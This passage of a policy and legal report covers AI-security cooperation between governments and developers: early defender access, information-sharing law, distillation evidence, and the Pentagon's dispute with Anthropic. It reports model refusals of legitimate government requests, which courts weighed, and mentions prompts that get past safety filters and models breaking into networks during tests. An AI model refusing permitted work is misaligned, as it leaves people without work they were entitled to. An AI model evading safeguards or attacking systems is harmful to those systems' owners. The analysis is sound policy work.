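Thirty days may also be too short for the most dangerous models. The British institute estimated in 2024 that light and standard tests take two to four weeks when run in sequence, and that elevated testing takes several weeks more. Evaluators could therefore run out of time just after finding a reason to continue. The parties need to decide beforehand whether the developer will then wait, release the model with some abilities blocked, or release it as planned. Since 30 days is a maximum, they could also agree to end the review early if evaluators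 find nothing worrying in the first tests.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic gave chosen defenders early access to a model before the order introduced trusted partners. In April 2026 the company decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

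On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new members were based in more than 15 countries and worked in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

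In a progress report of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version.

Repairs were much slower where volunteers had to make them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, but only 75 had been fixed. The count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Finding flaws early is of little use to an organisation that cannot fix them, so a programme like this needs to pay for repairs as well as searches.

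Anthropic and OpenAI originally decided themselves who would receive their models. The government's influence grew in the summer. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June, it gave the government the partners' names. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

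In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because officials can control who gets early access without approving the general release. In messages the government has withheld, officials told companies which partners could have a model, which suggests a stronger role than the word "collaborate" in the order implies.

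There are still no criteria for choosing partners. The order gives only two aims, promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A large bank, a small water company and a security firm could all qualify under these aims. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among the "hottest tickets in corporate America". In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be partners.

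Companies have good commercial reasons to want early access. Anthropic wants to give important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" over attackers, but the companies it chooses also gain an advantage over their competitors. The launch partners listed on its *Project Glasswing* page include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A security firm can develop services around a model that its competitors have never seen. A bank can fix flaws that its competitors still have, and tell customers it has done so.

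This advantage is easier to justify when others benefit too. If Cisco fixes its network equipment or the Linux Foundation helps to fix Linux, everyone who uses the product is safer, including organisations that were not chosen. A bank that scans only its own systems mainly protects itself and its customers. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Most of them buy their software and have few people who could repair it, so they would probably gain more if their suppliers had access.

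The government and developers could turn this reasoning into a few published tests for trusted partners:

- how many people depend on the software that the organisation maintains;
- whether it has the staff to repair what it finds;
- whether it can protect the model and the list of unrepaired flaws;
- whether it will use early access only for defence, and not to develop products.

If two direct competitors both pass, they should get the model on the same day. They would still have an advantage over companies that fail, but those companies would at least know what to improve.

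How many partners to include is harder to decide, because every addition raises the risk of the model leaking, while organisations left out remain exposed. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. Choosing partners one at a time can protect the most widely used software, but with so many organisations in need, most will have to rely on patches from their suppliers and on models safe enough for general release.

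## Protecting shared information in law

Before approving a report to the government, a company lawyer will want to know who else could obtain it, whether anyone could use it against the company, and whether sending it breaks some other law. On these points, American law offers reassuring protection for technical signs of cyber-attacks but much weaker protection for findings about what an AI model can do, even though companies already have more reason to keep those findings to themselves.

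Much of the difference comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). It allows companies to share signs of attacks, and ways of stopping them, with each other and with the government, and it protects companies that do so.

### What the 2015 Act covers

The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat or a weakness, such as a suspicious pattern of traffic or a method of defeating a security control. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cybersecurity threat must involve a possible unauthorised effort to harm an information system or the data in it, but many dangerous uses of AI harm people without harming a computer.

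| What the developer has learned | Does the 2015 Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| An account is probing a water company's login pages | Yes, as malicious reconnaissance |
| A model has found an unknown flaw in a browser | Yes, as a security vulnerability |
| A prompt makes a model reveal other users' data | Probably, because it defeats a control that protects data |
| A prompt gets past a filter on nerve-agent questions | Doubtful, because the filter protects people and not a computer system |
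| A model scores very highly on a general hacking test | Doubtful, because the score describes an ability and not a particular threat or flaw |
| A model can help someone design a pathogen | No |

The doubtful answers are a reading of the text, and a cautious lawyer would assume that the Act does not apply to them.

### Can the public obtain it?

Agencies must refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for indicators and defensive measures they receive under the 2015 Act. According to the U.S. Code, sharing this material does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. The 2015 Act treats the material as proprietary only if the sender says it is, so the company should mark it. Compulsory and voluntary cyber incident reports to CISA are similarly exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, according to the statutory text on CustomsMobile.

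A company has to rely on more general rules to protect a capability finding. Freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the company should show that it keeps the finding private and get a written assurance that the agency will too. Before releasing such material, an agency normally has to notify the company, which can sue to stop the release. None of these exemptions allows an agency to withhold records from Congress.

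The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. An official who does so can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. But the company cannot sue under this law, and a prosecution would not make the information secret again.

Companies can also protect information through the programme for protected critical infrastructure information, which CISA runs under a 2002 law. It covers non-public information about the weaknesses of essential systems such as water and power, and about threats to them. The company has to submit the information voluntarily, with a written statement asking for protection. The information is then exempt from public records requests, and if the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The programme would easily cover a warning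 about an attack on a waterworks, but probably not a report on a model's knowledge of viruses.

### Can a regulator or prosecutor use it?

Under the 2015 Act, no federal, state or local agency may use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. Because the ban covers only lawful activities, it might not protect a company whose report reveals that it broke the law. Agencies may still use indicators when they write cybersecurity rules, so a company's report could contribute to a regulation that later binds it.

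Prosecutors have more freedom and may use indicators to prosecute hacking, identity fraud, espionage and trade-secret theft, as well as offences arising from specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. These powers are mainly useful against attackers, but the law's text does not exempt the company that sent the report. Criminal defendants may also obtain an indicator if other law requires prosecutors to disclose it, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*.

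The Act does not prevent a regulator from using a capability finding that falls outside its scope. The company then depends on its agreement with the agency, which might not bind other agencies. A developer dealing with CAISI should ask which other agencies will see the finding and whether they have accepted the same limits on its use.

### Can anyone sue?

Suppose a developer mistakenly reports the Brazilian software firm from the earlier example as a source of attacks. If the firm sues over the report in an American court, the judge must promptly dismiss the case, provided the developer followed the Act. The U.S. Code sets out this safe harbour in *Protection from liability*.

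The safe harbour generally covers electronic reports to the government only if they go through the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The exceptions are follow-up messages about an indicator already shared and messages from a regulated company to its own regulator about a threat. The president may add another federal entry point, but not the Pentagon or the NSA. A developer that emails its first warning directly to the NSA or CAISI may therefore lose the protection from lawsuits, although the warning should still be exempt from public records requests. The developer can avoid this by submitting the warning through the official process first and then discussing it with the specialists.

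The safe harbour covers the sharing of information but not the security failure behind a report, so customers can still sue over a break-in. The Act also creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one.

### Does it expose customers' data?

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the indicator itself or by using software to do so. In the Brazilian case, the company can include the suspected attacker's network address and requests but should remove the other clients' requests. "Knows" is a fairly weak standard, since a company that has not looked closely may know very little.

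The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allow this sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The phrase matters because the Stored Communications Act bars many online services from volunteering even basic customer records to the government, except in cases such as an emergency or the protection of their own systems. They may give such records, without the contents of messages, to another company. It isn't settled how far this law applies to chatbots. The 2015 Act makes the question less important for indicators, but a report that a customer was asking about pathogens would have to fit the emergency exception for danger to life.

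An American statute does not override foreign privacy law, so a developer with clients in Brazil or France also has to comply with the rules there.

### Is telling a colleague or an ally an illegal export?

Under the Commerce Department's export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This applies to an engineer on a work visa, but not to permanent residents or refugees. Controlled technology includes information needed to produce many dangerous pathogens. A wilful breach of these rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Separate State Department rules cover weapons. Information about nuclear-weapon design can be secret by law from the moment it exists, even if nobody in government produced it.

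So Hersman's warning about prosecution is well founded, but it applies to some parts of a report more than others. A statement that a model helped novices grow a listed virus describes a result and is unlikely to be controlled technology on its own, but the corrected laboratory steps the model gave them might well be. A developer can write two documents. The first gives the score, the type of danger and the safeguards affected, and can go to a wider group once export counsel has checked it. The second contains the model's answers and goes only to recipients who are cleared or licensed to have them.

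Warning UK AISI is harder than warning CAISI, because sending controlled technology to Britain is an export even though Britain is an ally. The 2015 Act does not help, because its definition of the organisations that may share indicators excludes foreign powers. The Commerce rules on hacking tools already exempt information exchanged to get a software flaw fixed or to respond to an incident. They have no matching exemption for reports of biological or chemical abilities, although other exceptions may cover some of them. A government that wants its allies to receive such warnings could add an exemption limited to named testing bodies and secure channels. Until then, a developer should get a licence or written advice before it discovers anything, because an application made during an emergency will probably arrive too late.

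### The 2015 Act's expiry date

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and lawmakers have since renewed it only for short periods.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| Late 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second short gap, a new law extends it to 30 September 2026 |
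| Autumn 2026 | A temporary funding law extends it to 11 December 2026 |

None of this changed the Act's substance, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) noted of the February law. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) reports that the February law also applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that kept sharing during the gaps therefore regained their protection, but they could not have known this when they decided to share. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing.

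As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire in less than a week. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. The bill would also add a definition of AI and rules on AI used for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). A definition of AI would not by itself bring pathogen findings under the Act, because the meaning of "cybersecurity threat" would also have to change.

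The defence bill has stalled in the Senate, and in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has separately held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech. In July, industry groups warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

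Information that companies share before the Act expires stays protected afterwards. A standing agreement should name another source of legal protection for anything they share later. The critical infrastructure programme is the obvious choice, since the law behind it has no expiry date, but it does not protect companies that share with each other.

### Competition law

American competition (antitrust) law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally rule agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output illegal without considering the parties' justifications. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and private parties can all bring cases, and private parties who win can normally collect three times their losses.

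In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement to reassure companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies reasoned that this information is usually technical and limited, unlike prices, output or business plans. The Justice Department had taken the same view in an October 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to exchange real-time information about attacks. The institute's plan limited discussion to security and banned talk about prices, purchasing and future products.

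The 2015 Act went further by exempting the exchange of indicators for cybersecurity purposes from antitrust law. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, market division or boycotts, or the exchange of price or cost information, customer lists or future competitive plans.

The 2014 statement still matters for AI findings outside the Act, but it offers less protection than an exemption would. It describes how two agencies intend to use their discretion, and a court hearing a private case may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the statement does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development, models' capabilities or release dates. The agencies also warned companies not to use security as "a cover to fix prices", according to the National Law Review.

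Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most safety cooperation is probably lawful already. Testing each other's models or exchanging incident reports would probably survive a court's weighing of benefits and harms. But a company can still be put off by the cost of proving this, so Felstead proposes four remedies:

- Congress could widen a 1993 law on joint research. The law guarantees that courts will weigh benefits against harms, and lets registered partners limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead would extend it to temporary, reviewable pauses in development.
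- Congress could copy the 2015 Act's exemption for AI. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk".
- The two agencies could replace their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety.
- A developer could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say, and it can change its mind later.

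The last option needs no new law. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided it because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. The agencies began collecting views on new guidelines in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspected that they wanted to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust work, thought existing law was probably flexible enough but offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology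 Q3 2026 Update* (2026) described a private lawsuit that accused leading developers of coordinating to slow progress.

A joint pause is very different from an exchange of warnings because it limits output, which is the main thing antitrust law is meant to prevent. Felstead notes that developers would not break antitrust law if they paused because another law required it. A government that thinks a pause is necessary should therefore order one openly under a statute and reserve the safe harbour for information sharing.

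### Pooling evidence of distillation

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that they would use the Frontier Model Forum to share evidence of Chinese-linked industrial espionage. Their main concern was distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused Chinese companies of it, and outside experts suspected that DeepSeek had copied Google's Gemini in the same way. FDD, a national security think tank, welcomed the plan in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) but expected antitrust law to hamper it.

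The companies wanted to pool their evidence because a distiller can avoid detection by spreading requests among them. Suppose each of three companies investigates any group of linked accounts that sends it more than 50,000 requests a day. A distiller who sends 20,000 a day to each company stays below every threshold, though the total is 60,000. If the companies compare payment details and network addresses, they can see that the accounts belong together.

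Whether the 2015 Act protects this exchange depends on how the distiller gained access. Under the Act, an action is not a threat if it "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Using stolen passwords or breaking into a system would be a much clearer case of a threat than paying for an account and asking millions of ordinary questions. Using fake names or disguising locations falls in between. Developers can argue that their contracts with businesses are not consumer terms, but they would still have to show an effort to harm the security or confidentiality of a system. They should record signs of intrusion or fraud as well as the suspected copying, and design the exchange to be lawful even without the exemption.

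| Item | Antitrust risk | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses, payment fingerprints and sign-up details of suspect accounts | Low | Share, after removing uninvolved people's data |
| Timing and wording patterns in suspect requests | Low | Share the pattern and a few examples |
| Methods of detecting or blocking distillation | Low | Share, for security use only |
| Number of requests from a suspect account | Moderate | Give a broad range |
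| Total usage, sales or spare computing capacity | High | Leave out |
| Prices, discounts and costs | High | Leave out |
| Customer lists | High | Leave out, and let Forum staff match coded identifiers of suspect accounts |
| Release dates and product plans | High | Leave out |

Request numbers are difficult to share because they are evidence of distillation but also give competitors clues about a company's business. If the suspect is a large reseller, a rival could estimate how much the account is worth from its exact request volume. FDD raises a related concern that companies might have to share a lot of user data or other information they use to set prices.

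AI companies may tell each other that a reseller looks suspicious, but agreeing not to serve it could be an illegal boycott. Each company should decide alone whether to close the reseller's account, and keep a record of its reasons.

The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The public advisory makes the developers' legal position easier, because if several of them tighten their checks after it, they can explain the change by pointing to the advisory, without relying on a private meeting between rivals. It doesn't prove that the Forum's exchange worked, since the agencies have sources of their own.

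Distillation is not itself illegal, as Reuters noted in November, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. FDD wants the agencies to update the 2014 statement to cover distillation, and Congress to amend the 2015 Act to explicitly cover cooperation between AI companies. Any amendment should specify the conduct that companies may share information about, such as using false identities to collect outputs on a large scale. If it covered every breach of a developer's terms, the largest companies could exchange information about any customer building a rival product.

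### Negligence and collusion behind a safe harbour

A law meant to encourage honesty can mainly protect careless developers. Suppose a developer ignores a known security weakness for months, thieves copy its model weights, and the developer then files a prompt report. The public cannot see the report, a regulator may be unable to use it, and the developer's customers may never learn that they have grounds to sue.

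The 2015 Act partly addresses this worry because it leaves other reporting duties and whistleblower protections in place. A new safe harbour for AI findings could make the limit clearer by protecting the report but not the facts in it. A regulator could not quote a company's report against it, but could still inspect the company's computers, interview staff and prove the same weakness. The protection should depend on reporting within a fixed time, and exclude anyone who knowingly hid a danger or lied about it. Companies would get less certainty than they want, though honest ones would lose little.

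Preventing collusion requires different limits. Ferguson thought that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and the companies asking for an exemption include the market leaders. The Law Reform Institute's phrase "frontier model risk" is broad enough that a developer could argue it covers sharing release dates, unless the bill's exceptions rule them out. A closed list of permitted subjects would be safer, combined with the 2015 Act's ban on exchanging prices, customer lists and competitive plans. The exchange should keep minutes that antitrust officials can inspect, and smaller developers should be able to join on the same terms. The institute's draft would already let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even where the exemption applies, which is a useful check.

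### Confidentiality in Britain and the European Union

Britain has no single equivalent of the 2015 Act. UK AISI belongs to a government department, so anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The department can refuse if disclosure would be a breach of confidence that the company could sue over. It can also withhold records to protect commercial interests, but then has to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Information from the intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, has an absolute exemption. The centre has promised not to pass a company's information to the data-protection regulator without asking the company first. This promise resembles the American limit on regulatory use, but it rests on a written understanding between the centre and the regulator rather than a statute.

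The European Union's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain from developers. But the AI Office is a regulator, so it can use information from a company to enforce the Act against that company. The Act does not give developers the protection from enforcement that the American law offers for cyber indicators.

European competition law is also stricter about informal exchanges of information. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that the Commission can act against companies for exchanging information without proving that they had a formal agreement. In February 2026, Britain's competition authority began investigating suspected information-sharing between hotel chains through a common data supplier. An American exemption would not protect the Frontier Model Forum's members from either authority. Before pooling evidence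 about European accounts, they need to check that the exchange complies with European competition and privacy law.

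## Writing contracts that limit dependence on either side

Cooperation on security can make a government and an AI company depend on each other more than either intended. If a military command builds its intelligence work around one model, the supplier can disrupt that work by refusing a task, replacing the model with one that behaves differently or withdrawing the service. The supplier is vulnerable too, because the government that buys from it also issues export licences and security clearances and can shut it out of other markets, as the June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models showed.

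Each side's dependence on the other came up at a meeting in February 2026. The Pentagon told Anthropic that if the company kept two limits on military use of its model Claude, the government would exclude it as a security risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threat to exclude Anthropic relied on the company's need for government approval, and the threat to force it to supply Claude made sense only if the government needed the model.

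### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on the Pentagon than on commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these bans existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block any use. The bans were already in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic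 a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

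Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate how much AI can learn about people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company left military decisions to the Pentagon and had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer later told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it.

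The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use force within the law, without a supplier's veto. Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials phone the company in real time to request an exception to a ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

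If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the proposed phone call was a bad idea, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. But Anthropic would have had a say only over exceptions to the two bans, not over uses the contract already allowed. The Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier without such limits, and it said it had several to choose from.

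On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers security and can be barred from government work. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated.

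Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they did not reach one. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court. It won in California and lost in Washington.

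| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
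| Decision | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence of danger. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Under the Pentagon's own rules, its under secretary for intelligence should have made the assessment. Nothing in the record showed that officials had seriously considered milder measures, which the law required them to do.

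Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin replied that many other software suppliers could do the same with their updates, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested every new Claude model before using it.

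The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

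The court pointed to government requests that Claude had refused. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved these problems. In the case the California ruling describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security users. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how the military version would behave, but they do show that a supplier's training can get in the way of legitimate government work.

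The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The majority in Washington reasoned that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when negotiations failed, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. This timeline explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The California court considered that wider ban and struck it down.

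Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress meant the 2018 law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose.

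On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

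For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department, but other federal agencies may use Claude. The government has been inconsistent. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. By the spring, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, and CAISI still had a testing agreement with the company.

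The Washington ruling could affect many other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it sends updates. Contractors also can't be sure whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some may drop Anthropic entirely. A narrow exclusion may therefore have some of the effect of the wider ban that the California court struck down.

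### What other developers accepted

Seven companies agreed in spring 2026 to let the military use their technology for any lawful purpose on classified networks. Claw Times, citing the Guardian, lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

OpenAI's terms are the best known, because the company published part of them. According to OpenAI, they allow "all lawful purposes" but do not let the model independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the company later added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

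Anthropic and OpenAI both say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted to ban these uses even if they were legal, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on existing law and policy. The difference matters most where the law is permissive. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) points out that American authorities may lawfully buy commercial data about people. AI could combine such data on a scale much like mass surveillance. OpenAI's added ban narrows this gap, though officials could still argue about what counts as "deliberate" tracking.

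The Pentagon can also change its own policies. According to TechYes (2026), OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. In June the White House told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version, so if the new one is looser, the two sides could disagree about which applies. A contract should specify which version applies and who settles any dispute.

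Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in OpenAI's published wording. His experience gives his view some weight, but he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that all four agreements of July 2025 provide for a two-way exchange of information. Many pages are heavily redacted, and the only contract for classified networks in the release is OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot fully compare its terms with Google's or xAI's.

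According to The Intercept (2026), the files also show that the Pentagon wanted a custom OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". This is understandable, since military planners ask many questions that a public chatbot should refuse. However, the phrase does not specify which refusals should remain. The wording also may not have been final, and it does not show how the delivered model behaves.

The contracts also make the companies advisers, who are expected to help the Pentagon understand the risks of coming AI models and avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that she doubted they were fit for this, pointing out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests. An agency that buys a model and relies on its maker to describe the dangers depends on that company for both the product and the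 advice about it, so it should get a second opinion from CAISI or another evaluator that sells nothing.

### Clauses to negotiate before signing

The White House's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, sets out what national security agencies now want from suppliers. Section 2(c) says that no company or adversary may have the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

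Section 3(b), the rule on ending contracts, applies to companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Exceptions can last up to a year, and agencies must report them to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, so a company should ask for a written warning and a chance to fix the problem before termination.

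Each side can still protect its main interests in the contract. The terms in the last column are a starting point for negotiation.

| Clause | What the government wants | What the company wants | Possible term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Freedom to do anything lawful | A few firm bans | A short list of banned uses with examples, and exceptions agreed in writing beforehand |
| Model changes | A model that keeps behaving as it did in tests | Freedom to fix faults and retire old models | A fixed version for 12 months, and no replacement until the agency has tested it |
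| Switching off | No outside control | A way to stop theft or serious misuse | A copy on government machines for critical work, and listed grounds for suspending anything else |
| Data rights | No outsider reading requests or training on them | Reports of faults | The agency keeps its data and sends examples with the secrets removed |
| Portability | An easy move to another supplier | Protection for model weights | The agency owns its instructions, test questions and records, in common formats |
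| Notice and exit | Time to find a replacement | Payment, and no further penalty for leaving | 180 days' notice from either side, with paid help during the move |

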